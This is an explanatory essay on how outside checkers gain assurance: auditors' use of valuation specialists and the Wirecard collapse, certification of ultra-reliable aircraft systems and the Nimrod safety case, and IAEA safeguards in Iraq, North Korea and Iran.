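*Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists* (Griffith and Hammersley, 2019), a working paper, draws on telephone interviews with 28 audit partners and managers in 2012 and 14 valuation specialists in 2015. All worked in the US for the four largest accounting firms or three other national firms, and nearly all the auditors used specialists from their own firm. The interviewer asked each person to start with their most recent job, to avoid hearing only about the most memorable ones. The firms chose the interviewees, and people may describe their own habits favourably, so the figures show what experienced auditors say they do rather than how often they do it.

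Specialists did many of the hardest parts. Auditors reported that specialists were responsible for evaluating discount rates and similar inputs 98% of the time and the valuation method 93% of the time. Auditors usually tested the underlying data and the company's own forecasts themselves. The specialists gave conclusions on the parts they had examined, but never on the balance in the accounts. A specialist might write only that the company had used a rate of 10% where the specialist's own calculation gave 12%. For the delivery company, this difference would cut the value from $100 million to $80 million, and the auditor would have to work out whether it mattered.

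Of the 28 auditors, 27 also filtered the information that passed from the company to the specialist, mostly to save time. When a specialist disagreed with the company, the auditors usually asked the company for an explanation. This sometimes produced information that the specialist had lacked. In other cases, the auditors decided that the difference was too small to matter.

Half of the specialists described disagreements with the audit team. Some worked towards a shared view, but 13 of the 14 said they ultimately left such decisions to the auditors. Of the 28 auditors, 24 edited the specialist's final memo. Some edits were harmless, such as clearer wording or a reference to related work. But some auditors deleted passages that contradicted the rest of the file, and one explained that the specialist's conclusions had to be identical to the audit team's.

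Auditors can reasonably argue that they should have the last word, since they know the company better and see evidence that the specialist does not. Editing the memo is harder to defend, because anyone who reads the file later will think two experts agreed when one had doubts. Griffith concluded in *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (2019), an article on the same interviews, that auditors use specialists "to create comfort, but not insight", which is close to Power's complaint about auditing in general.

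An auditor may read a specialist's doubts and still not act on them. In the doctoral dissertation *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates* (2014), Griffith tested how auditors respond to specialists' caveats. The caveats improved the judgement of auditors who found the company less credible, but those who found it more credible discounted them and judged a biased estimate to be more reasonable. The Wisconsin School of Business' *Auditors* (2017) describes a case at the mortgage lender New Century, where specialists at the accounting firm KPMG recorded problems with the company's figures. The audit partner ignored their warning and let New Century file its accounts uncorrected.

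The PCAOB has since rewritten its rules on specialists to require clearer communication and more attention to contradictory evidence. Griffith and Hammersley expected little to change, because the new rules do not require auditors to learn about valuation and do not address the editing of memos.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, the country's main share index. It said that it referred merchants to three partner companies, which processed their card payments and owed Wirecard most of the fees. By Wirecard's own figures, this business earned most of the group's operating profit. But most of the money never reached an account in Wirecard's name. The partners supposedly paid it into accounts that a trustee managed in Singapore, as security in case the partners suffered losses.

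Wirecard's bookkeepers did not see individual payments into these accounts. Each quarter they entered a single balance that the trustee had confirmed. The auditor, EY, also received confirmations from the trustee, so the figures inevitably matched the books. The partners also confirmed to EY what they owed. The PCAOB cites a *Financial Times* report that EY went three years without checking the bank statements, and refers to a potential failure to confirm the money directly with the bank in Singapore.

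EY appeared to have the strongest kind of substitute for direct knowledge, a confirmation from an outside party. But the confirmation came from a trustee that worked for Wirecard, not from the bank.

After the *Financial Times* published articles questioning Wirecard's business, the company's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes six months of late documents and postponed interviews. Almost all the documents were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. For 2016 to 2018, it traced €85 million of the partners' payments to statements from Wirecard's own bank. For about €1 billion more, it had only the word of the trustee, who had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered Wirecard's inquiries. KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue existed.

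By then a new trustee, a law firm in the Philippines, had supposedly moved the money to two banks there. KPMG visited the banks in March 2020, and a branch employee at one said the balances were held for Wirecard. The account statements did not mention Wirecard. EY passed on scanned confirmations that did, but KPMG wanted confirmations directly from the banks' responsible departments, and the pandemic had delayed these. KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. The records matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%, and KPMG had so far found no strong reason to doubt them. But the match, like the trustee's balances, did not show that any customer had paid.

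Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts. This was true, but the announcement left out that KPMG could not establish whether the revenue was real. The NZ Herald reported that the chief executive, Markus Braun, told journalists nobody had reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances". Days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard argued that the revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit and cited the balance confirmations.

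In June 2020, EY refused to sign Wirecard's 2019 accounts because it lacked evidence that the money existed. Both Philippine banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were forgeries. Wirecard announced on 22 June that €1.9 billion was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. It filed for insolvency three days later.

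In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. Thousands of investors also sought damages from EY. Many hoped to use a German procedure in which one court settles the questions common to their lawsuits. A Munich court ruled in February 2025 that they could not use this procedure, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in October 2026 (Abendzeitung, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). According to Schebitz's *Wirecard* (2026), this was because the old version of the law on such cases does not cover claims against auditors.

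The ruling therefore left open whether EY owes investors anything. The investors' lawyers welcomed it because they can now try to resume the individual lawsuits that courts had suspended, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The criminal trial over Wirecard's collapse has lasted four years, and dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard* (2026) gives 14 January as the verdict date.

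### What the new confirmation rules can and cannot do

The PCAOB's earlier standard on confirmations presumed that auditors would confirm customers' debts but had no such rule for cash. Its replacement, AS 2310, requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties, or to get equally good evidence by looking directly at the records of a knowledgeable outside source, for instance through read-only access to the bank's system. The PCAOB states that the rule applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

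The PCAOB mentioned Wirecard as one of the frauds that drew attention to confirming cash, but its standards did not govern that audit because Wirecard had not registered its shares in the US. IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310* noted that the international standards did not change at the same time.

No rule on confirmations can guarantee an honest reply. An auditor who had written to the wrong branch in the Philippines might have received the same assurance that KPMG heard in March 2020. Writing to an address that the auditor has found independently makes such deception harder, but the company could still have an accomplice in the right department. International standards already allowed EY to write to the bank in Singapore, and the PCAOB observed in 2023 that the manuals of many large audit firms recommended or required confirming cash.

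## How can anyone certify a failure rate too low to test?

Some airliner systems, such as the computers that move the control surfaces, would cause a crash if they failed. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design, the manufacturer must show that such a failure is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen even once in the lives of all the aircraft of that type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, gives this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

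The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. They couldn't practically add up every possible failure to check this, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours.

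The target of one in a billion therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. If an aircraft had 500 such failure types and each only just met the target, their combined rate would be five times what the British regulators intended. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

### Why testing cannot show it

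If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of one in a billion or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / (1 in a billion) = 3 billion hours

This calculation applies the auditor's rule of three to hours instead of invoices. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to complete the test, and a thousand aircraft would take 342 years, if none of them failed.

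Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten such a test for software. Software does not wear out. Its mistakes are there from the first day, and it fails when an input during a flight happens to trigger one.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement still requires too much testing. Butler and Finelli examined data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five similar programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

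Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a system received one input a day and a tester could try one every tenth of a second, the test would take about 16 months. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is hardly any idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and sees no failures in 10,000 hours, should expect only an even chance of seeing none in the next 10,000. By the same reasoning, the chance of 100 million hours without a failure, which a large fleet might fly, is about one in 10,000. Anyone more confident than this must have had other grounds for confidence before the test.

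Both researchers later contributed to *conservative Bayesian* methods, which make those other grounds explicit. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that a program contains no dangerous mistakes, and assumes the worst about the remaining 10%. After 10,000 clean hours, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 is at most 2.6%, a large improvement on 50%. But the worst-case chance of a failure over the next 100 million hours is still almost 10%, so the test has barely reduced the original doubt. The method is useful for modest claims, or for deciding how quickly to expand a fleet, but the assessor cannot use it to check whether the initial 90% was justified.

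Ladkin (2005) recommended giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible because many systems can tolerate failure rates far higher than one in a billion hours.

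Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, even though its head of avionics admitted that the agency could not fully verify that software, according to *Design for Validation*.

### Sorting hazards by how bad they would be

The FAA accepts an argument built from smaller pieces instead of billions of test hours. The manufacturer first works out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or went wrong. It then sorts these *failure conditions* into five classes.

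| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Analysis the FAA expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | A check that the system cannot disturb others |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | The same check |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Often engineering judgement and the record of similar systems |
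| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or an overwhelmed crew | About 1 in 10 million | Usually a detailed analysis with calculated probabilities |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | The same, plus proof that no single failure can cause it |

The single-failure rule matters as much as the numbers. Designers must assume that any one part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and must ensure that the aircraft would survive. That is why airliners have several hydraulic systems and more than one engine.

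### Multiplying small risks

For the worst hazards, engineers usually draw a *fault tree*. It starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose an aircraft has a main flight computer and a standby, and would crash if both failed. The main computer fails once in a million flight hours. The standby fails once in 100,000 hours, but nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 100 hours. The chance that the standby is already broken when the crew need it is therefore at most 100/100,000, or one in a thousand. The chance of losing both is:

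1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

Engineers can estimate both failure rates from tests and service records, so they no longer need 342,000 years of testing. But the answer depends on how often mechanics test the standby. If they test it only every 1,000 hours, the risk is ten times too high.

The multiplication also assumes that the two computers fail independently. Suppose they sit side by side and a leaking pipe soaks them both once in ten million hours. That leak alone makes a crash a hundred times more likely than the target allows, and a better standby computer would not help. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a common power supply, a local fire or a sensor that feeds several systems. Manufacturers must treat two failures as a single failure unless they can show that the two are independent.

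A mistake in software that both computers run is also a shared cause. One remedy is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as one in a hundred per hour.

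They also described an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Some engineers disputed the experiment, and its programs were much less reliable than aircraft software. But repeating it with highly reliable programs would take too long. Two versions might fail together once in ten million hours, and a tester who ran them for a century would probably never see it happen.

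### Judging how the software was made

Because nobody can test complex software in every state it might enter, the FAA accepts *process assurance*, in which the certifier judges the software by how people designed, wrote and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C, from the industry body RTCA. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that cannot affect safety.

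At level A, developers must trace the code back to written requirements, and people other than the author must carry out many of the checks. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program deploys the brakes on the wings only when the aircraft is low, its wheels are turning and the pilot has armed the system, the tests must show that changing any one of these conditions alone can change whether the brakes deploy.

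These practices find mistakes, but it is hard to say how many remain. DO-178C does not attach a failure rate to any of its levels. A level A program is supposed to be good enough for a system that may fail only once in a billion hours, but nobody has measured whether following the standard produces such programs. Researchers have not established how much the costly level A testing rule improves safety. In 2000, Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* listed "some rigour" in the use of evidence about process among the field's research needs.

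The best evidence is that airliners have flown for decades with few accidents caused by software. This is reassuring about the whole system of design, redundancy, pilots and maintenance, but it doesn't show how much the software standard contributes. It also isn't enough to confirm the target. If a fleet flew 100 million hours without a particular software failure, the rule of three would rule out only rates above three per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target. The manufacturer would probably also have changed the software several times by then.

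### Arguing that a system is safe

Some regulators prescribe fewer methods and instead ask the developer for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. For example, the claim might be that leaking fuel cannot catch fire in a certain part of an aircraft. The argument might be that no surface there gets hot enough to ignite it, and the evidence might be temperature measurements and inspection records.

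Writing the argument down lets a reviewer look for flaws in it. The reviewer might notice, for instance, that the measurements come from a new aircraft, while the insulation on older ones has gaps. This reviewer may be a regulator, or the customer with help from an independent adviser. If nobody challenges a safety case, it is just a long argument in favour of the product, as the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod was.

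### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot air duct, in an area with no fire suppression system that the crew could not get to. Engineers had introduced the dangerous features in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

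The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, finished the year before the accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, a ministry project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

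According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the work instead became a "tickbox" exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot duct. At the handover meetings in 2004, the review found, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was left. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

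QinetiQ should have caught this. Haddon-Cave, quoted in The Independent, said it was supposed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience". But it never clarified its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting, and approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry had a manufacturer's analysis, its own review and an outside adviser's approval, but none of the three had properly examined the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

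BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and the review called the refuelling overflow only the most likely source of fuel. That uncertainty does not excuse the safety case, because the hazards were still unresolved however the fuel escaped.

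### Was the method at fault?

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. Defenders can fairly say that the Nimrod's safety case failed because people did not do the work, and that no method works if reviewers don't read what they are reviewing.

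The same failings kept recurring in safety cases. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general were too long, that outside consultants often wrote them without having seen the equipment, and that auditors checked the process rather than the content. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about the railways. Safety cases turn into paperwork so often that they need safeguards against it.

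Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", because people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find that it is. The armed services would write these cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. Few of the engineers at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. The new cases would be short and easy to understand, and staff would keep them up to date. Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in a statement titled *Nimrod Review* that the ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

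Bringing the work in-house stops a contractor from judging its own product, but the owner may also want a reassuring answer. The safety researcher Tim Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave cited, stressed that a safety case needs both someone to write it and someone with the skill to challenge it, and that the challenger is often missing.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous?

A challenger usually starts from a list of hazards that the developer has already sorted. In aviation, the manufacturer makes the first classification, and the FAA calls this step "necessarily qualitative", so there is no calculation to check. The FAA encourages manufacturers to discuss the classification early. Much of the later work depends on it. If the manufacturer calls a failure catastrophic, it must normally produce a detailed analysis, show that no single fault can cause the failure and develop the software to the strictest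 level. If it calls the same failure major, engineering judgement and a comparison with an older system may be enough.

The class can depend on what the manufacturer expects of pilots, because a failure is less serious if the crew will notice and correct it in time. The FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate the probability of crew errors, so it lets the analysis assume that pilots respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload manageable. Its 2024 guide also tells manufacturers to consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all. Boeing misjudged a hazard of this kind on the 737 MAX, as a later section explains.

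When a manufacturer rates a hazard too low, its engineers analyze it less and the regulator has less reason to look closely, so nobody may ever draw the fault tree that would have exposed the mistake.

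## How do nuclear inspectors check a state that may be hiding something?

Nuclear inspectors have to allow for the possibility that a state wants to mislead them. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, wants its aircraft to be safe as much as the regulator does, and if it rates a hazard too low, it has usually made a mistake. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material, under a system called *safeguards*.

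The state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration. The state may have given false figures for a declared plant or left out a whole plant. Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated almost entirely on the figures.

### Keeping accounts in kilograms

*Material accountancy* works like a shop's stock-take. The operator measures the material in the plant at the start of a period, everything that arrives or leaves, and what is there at the end. The state reports these figures to the IAEA, and the difference is the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

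MUF = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg, ships 650 kg and ends with a measured 546 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kg.

In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues compare this to how a bank tracks money. A bank can count its notes exactly, but plutonium in a working plant may be a liquid, a powder or a film inside a pipe, and every measurement of it has some error. MUF is therefore rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything. Statisticians estimate its standard error, the typical size of the discrepancy that measurement error alone would produce, and commonly set the alarm threshold at two to three times that amount.

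This would be enough to catch an employee stealing material, but a state can falsify the figures that go into the sum. Inspectors therefore measure randomly selected items themselves and compare the results with the operator's. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) explains that inspectors look for a large difference on any one item and for a consistent bias in the average, which could mean that the operator has taken a little material from many items.

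### What a 1% error can hide

Accountancy works worst at plants that handle material in bulk, such as reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the amount in 800 tonnes of spent fuel from power stations, a standard error of 1% in its annual balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

If the IAEA accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm should go off when MUF exceeds 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. A state that took exactly 132 kg would still escape half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be larger by the same margin again:

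(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is enough plutonium for about 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure. If the state took only 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if it had taken nothing.

The 80 kg figure assumes that all the errors are in the same direction, as they would be if a gauge on the main tank read 1% high all year. Errors that vary at random mostly cancel out. If the plant processed its plutonium in 100 equal batches, each with an independent error of 1%, the error on the total would be only 8 kg. This is why Burr's and Bonner's teams estimate the two kinds of error separately, and why it matters how often the operator recalibrates the instruments.

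In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005), a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, put the unexplained differences at reprocessing plants at 0.5% to 1% of the material that passes through them. He concluded that, unless someone informed on it, a state could divert a significant quantity without detection in about a month from a large plant, or in about a year from a pilot plant.

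Cochran also objected to the IAEA's timetable. The agency aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. Yet it estimates that a state could turn such material into bomb components in one to three weeks, or in seven to ten days if the material is already metal, assuming the state has everything else ready. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but Cochran argued that an alarm after a month would still leave diplomats no time to act.

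Critics such as Cochran make a strong case that accounting alone cannot safeguard a large bulk-handling plant. The IAEA also uses other measures, so whether its safeguards are adequate depends on how much those measures add.

### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

One remedy is to balance the accounts more often. If the same plant balanced its accounts every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg and have a standard error of about 7 kg. The IAEA would then have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 22 kg in a single month, and about a one-in-three chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

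Monthly balances produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of one, a plant that diverts nothing has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A patient state can also take less than a kilogram a month, which is too small to distinguish from measurement error in any single balance. Statisticians look for trends across a series of balances, but a badly calibrated instrument produces a trend too. A plant also cannot empty its tanks every month, so the operator has to estimate part of the closing stock while the plant is running.

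The other remedy is *containment and surveillance*, which means watching the material between measurements. After an inspector has measured a container, a seal can show whether anyone has opened it since. Nuclear Engineering International describes an electronic seal with a loop of optical fibre that records the time and length of every opening. Its makers embedded the electronics in epoxy and ceramic particles that block X-rays, to prevent anyone from studying the circuit and building a copy. Inspectors must examine the container and the wire as well as the seal, since a thief could cut through the back of the container without touching the seal.

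Cameras monitor storage halls and cooling ponds, and radiation detectors count fuel bundles as they leave some reactors. Some of these devices send encrypted data directly to the IAEA, so it can send inspectors less often. Inspectors also visit plants to compare them with their design drawings, partly to look for pipes the operator has not mentioned.

Together these measures give the IAEA *continuity of knowledge*, meaning that it can still trust an old measurement because it knows nobody has touched the material. They make diversion much riskier for the state than Cochran's arithmetic implies, since someone has to get the plutonium past the detectors. It is hard to say how much riskier, because no formula gives the chance that a state finds a route the cameras don't cover. Once a camera fails or a seal breaks, the inspectors have to measure the material again.

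### Iraq's correct accounts

Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq about twice a year. They went mainly to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, where they checked the highly enriched uranium fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for Iraq's research reactors, and always found it there. But Iraq spent most of the 1980s on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, with thousands of staff at several sites. Some of the staff worked at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not enter because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material in them.

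The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, inspectors followed a convoy of trucks out of a military base near Fallujah and photographed the equipment on board while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. The trucks carried huge magnets used to separate uranium isotopes. Most experts had dismissed this method as obsolete.

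Iraq had also planned to divert the material that the IAEA was checking. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract the uranium from the reactor fuel and make a single bomb between two inspections. Inspectors came in November 1990 and correctly found that all the fuel was in place, but their inspection did not reveal the plan or the secret enrichment plants.

### North Korea's samples

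In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990, in a single experiment on damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the laboratory to collect dust.

The inspectors could date the plutonium separation because plutonium contains an isotope that steadily decays into another element, americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The inspectors found signs that plutonium had been separated in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium, although it should have if both came from the same fuel.

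The IAEA concluded that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs showed two sites where North Korea appeared to have hidden nuclear waste. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the NPT. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

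The inspectors did better in North Korea than in Iraq because they used physical evidence that the state did not know how to fake. But the evidence came from a laboratory that North Korea had declared and let them enter. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium somewhere else, they would have had nothing to sample.

### Searching for undeclared plants

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the *Additional Protocol*, a model agreement that widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. A state that adopts it must report on its uranium mines, its production of centrifuges, its nuclear research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. Adoption is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought a protocol into force.

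Inspectors also began to take *environmental samples* routinely. They wipe a cloth over surfaces in a plant, and a laboratory analyzes particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a plant that should make only low-enriched fuel has produced weapons-grade uranium, a few specks will probably reveal it. Contamination in the laboratory could lead to a false accusation, so the IAEA opened a clean laboratory near Vienna in 1995. Each sample gets a code number that hides its origin, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

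The IAEA also buys commercial satellite images and reads trade data and scientific papers. These sources help inspectors choose where to look, but small plants are hard to find. Cochran quotes an estimate by the physicist Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for about one bomb, would take up about 500 square metres. It could look like an ordinary workshop from above. Such plants also leak very little, because they operate under vacuum and air leaks in rather than out.

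### Should inspectors treat every state alike?

Before these changes, the number of inspections depended mainly on how much nuclear material a state had declared, so Canada, Germany and Japan received a large share, while a country with one research reactor and a secret programme received very few. Under the IAEA's *state-level approach*, analysts consider the country as a whole and work out how it could get material for a bomb, such as by diverting spent fuel or building a secret enrichment plant. Inspectors then concentrate on the most plausible routes.

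When the IAEA set out to extend this approach to more states, Russia led the objections, and others, including Argentina, Brazil and Iran, also had doubts. They feared that the IAEA would treat states with the same legal duties differently because of officials' opinions about them. They also suspected that foreign intelligence would influence those opinions, and complained that the IAEA's staff were changing the system without a clear mandate from its members.

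The IAEA replied in 2013 and 2014 that it would use only objective factors, such as a state's nuclear facilities and technical abilities, and that no state would acquire new obligations. This did not fully answer the worry about intelligence. An intelligence service may know about a hidden plant, but may also be mistaken or want to embarrass a rival. If inspectors had ignored all such tips, they would have had less reason to suspect the waste sites in North Korea. But inspectors would lose the confidence of the states they inspect if they trusted tips too readily. The IAEA checks tips against its own evidence.

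### What the IAEA is willing to conclude

The IAEA publishes a statement of its conclusions every year. How far it goes depends on what each state has let inspectors check.

| What the state has accepted | What inspectors can check | The most that the IAEA will normally conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on all its material, plus the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA has finished evaluating the whole country | Declared material, and signs of undeclared activity | *All* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
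| The same, but the evaluation is unfinished | The same, so far without a full answer | *Declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Safeguards on all its material, but no Additional Protocol | Mainly declared material | *Declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Safeguards on particular items only (India, Israel and Pakistan) | Those items | Those items remained in peaceful activities |

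The IAEA's *broader conclusion* about a state rests on inspectors having found no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity. More than 70 states have received it in recent years. Like an auditor's limited assurance, the finding is only as reliable as the search behind it. The IAEA can inspect a state less often after reaching the broader conclusion, which gives governments a practical reason to accept the Additional Protocol.

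The broader conclusion in the table differs by one word from the next one down, which covers only declared material. Before 1991, Iraq could have passed a check on its declared material and failed the broader one. Taking "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" to mean that a country has no weapons programme is the same mistake as thinking a clean audit rules out fraud.

### Iran since June 2025

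Iran restricted inspectors well before its nuclear sites were bombed. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, stopped giving early notice of new plants and closed its centrifuge workshops to the IAEA. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for not cooperating over undeclared material and activities at several locations.

The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

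The most serious loss was the uranium stockpile. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that when the attacks began, Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, the 60% material would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick if Iran enriched it further, and the IAEA and Western governments believed in February 2026 that most of it was intact.

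The one-month target for checking Iran's highly enriched uranium had passed by the end of July 2025. In September, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the agency could not give "any conclusion or assurance" about Iran's nuclear programme unless full safeguards resumed.

Inspectors regained some access for a while. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo that month, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution in which it asked for details of the stockpile. By February 2026, according to Newsday, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once except a power station under construction. They had not visited the bombed ones. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its work. Since then it has reported inspections only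 at the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that, without reports and access, it would be unable to draw even the narrower conclusion in the table, that no declared material had been diverted. By June, the IAEA could no longer establish the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile, how many centrifuges Iran had, or whether it was still enriching uranium. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but inspectors could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

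None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful and that inspections cannot return to normal under threat of attack. It told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep its findings confidential. Iran's fear is understandable, since its declared sites have been bombed twice. But even if Iran has a good reason to refuse access, inspectors cannot treat that reason as evidence about the uranium.

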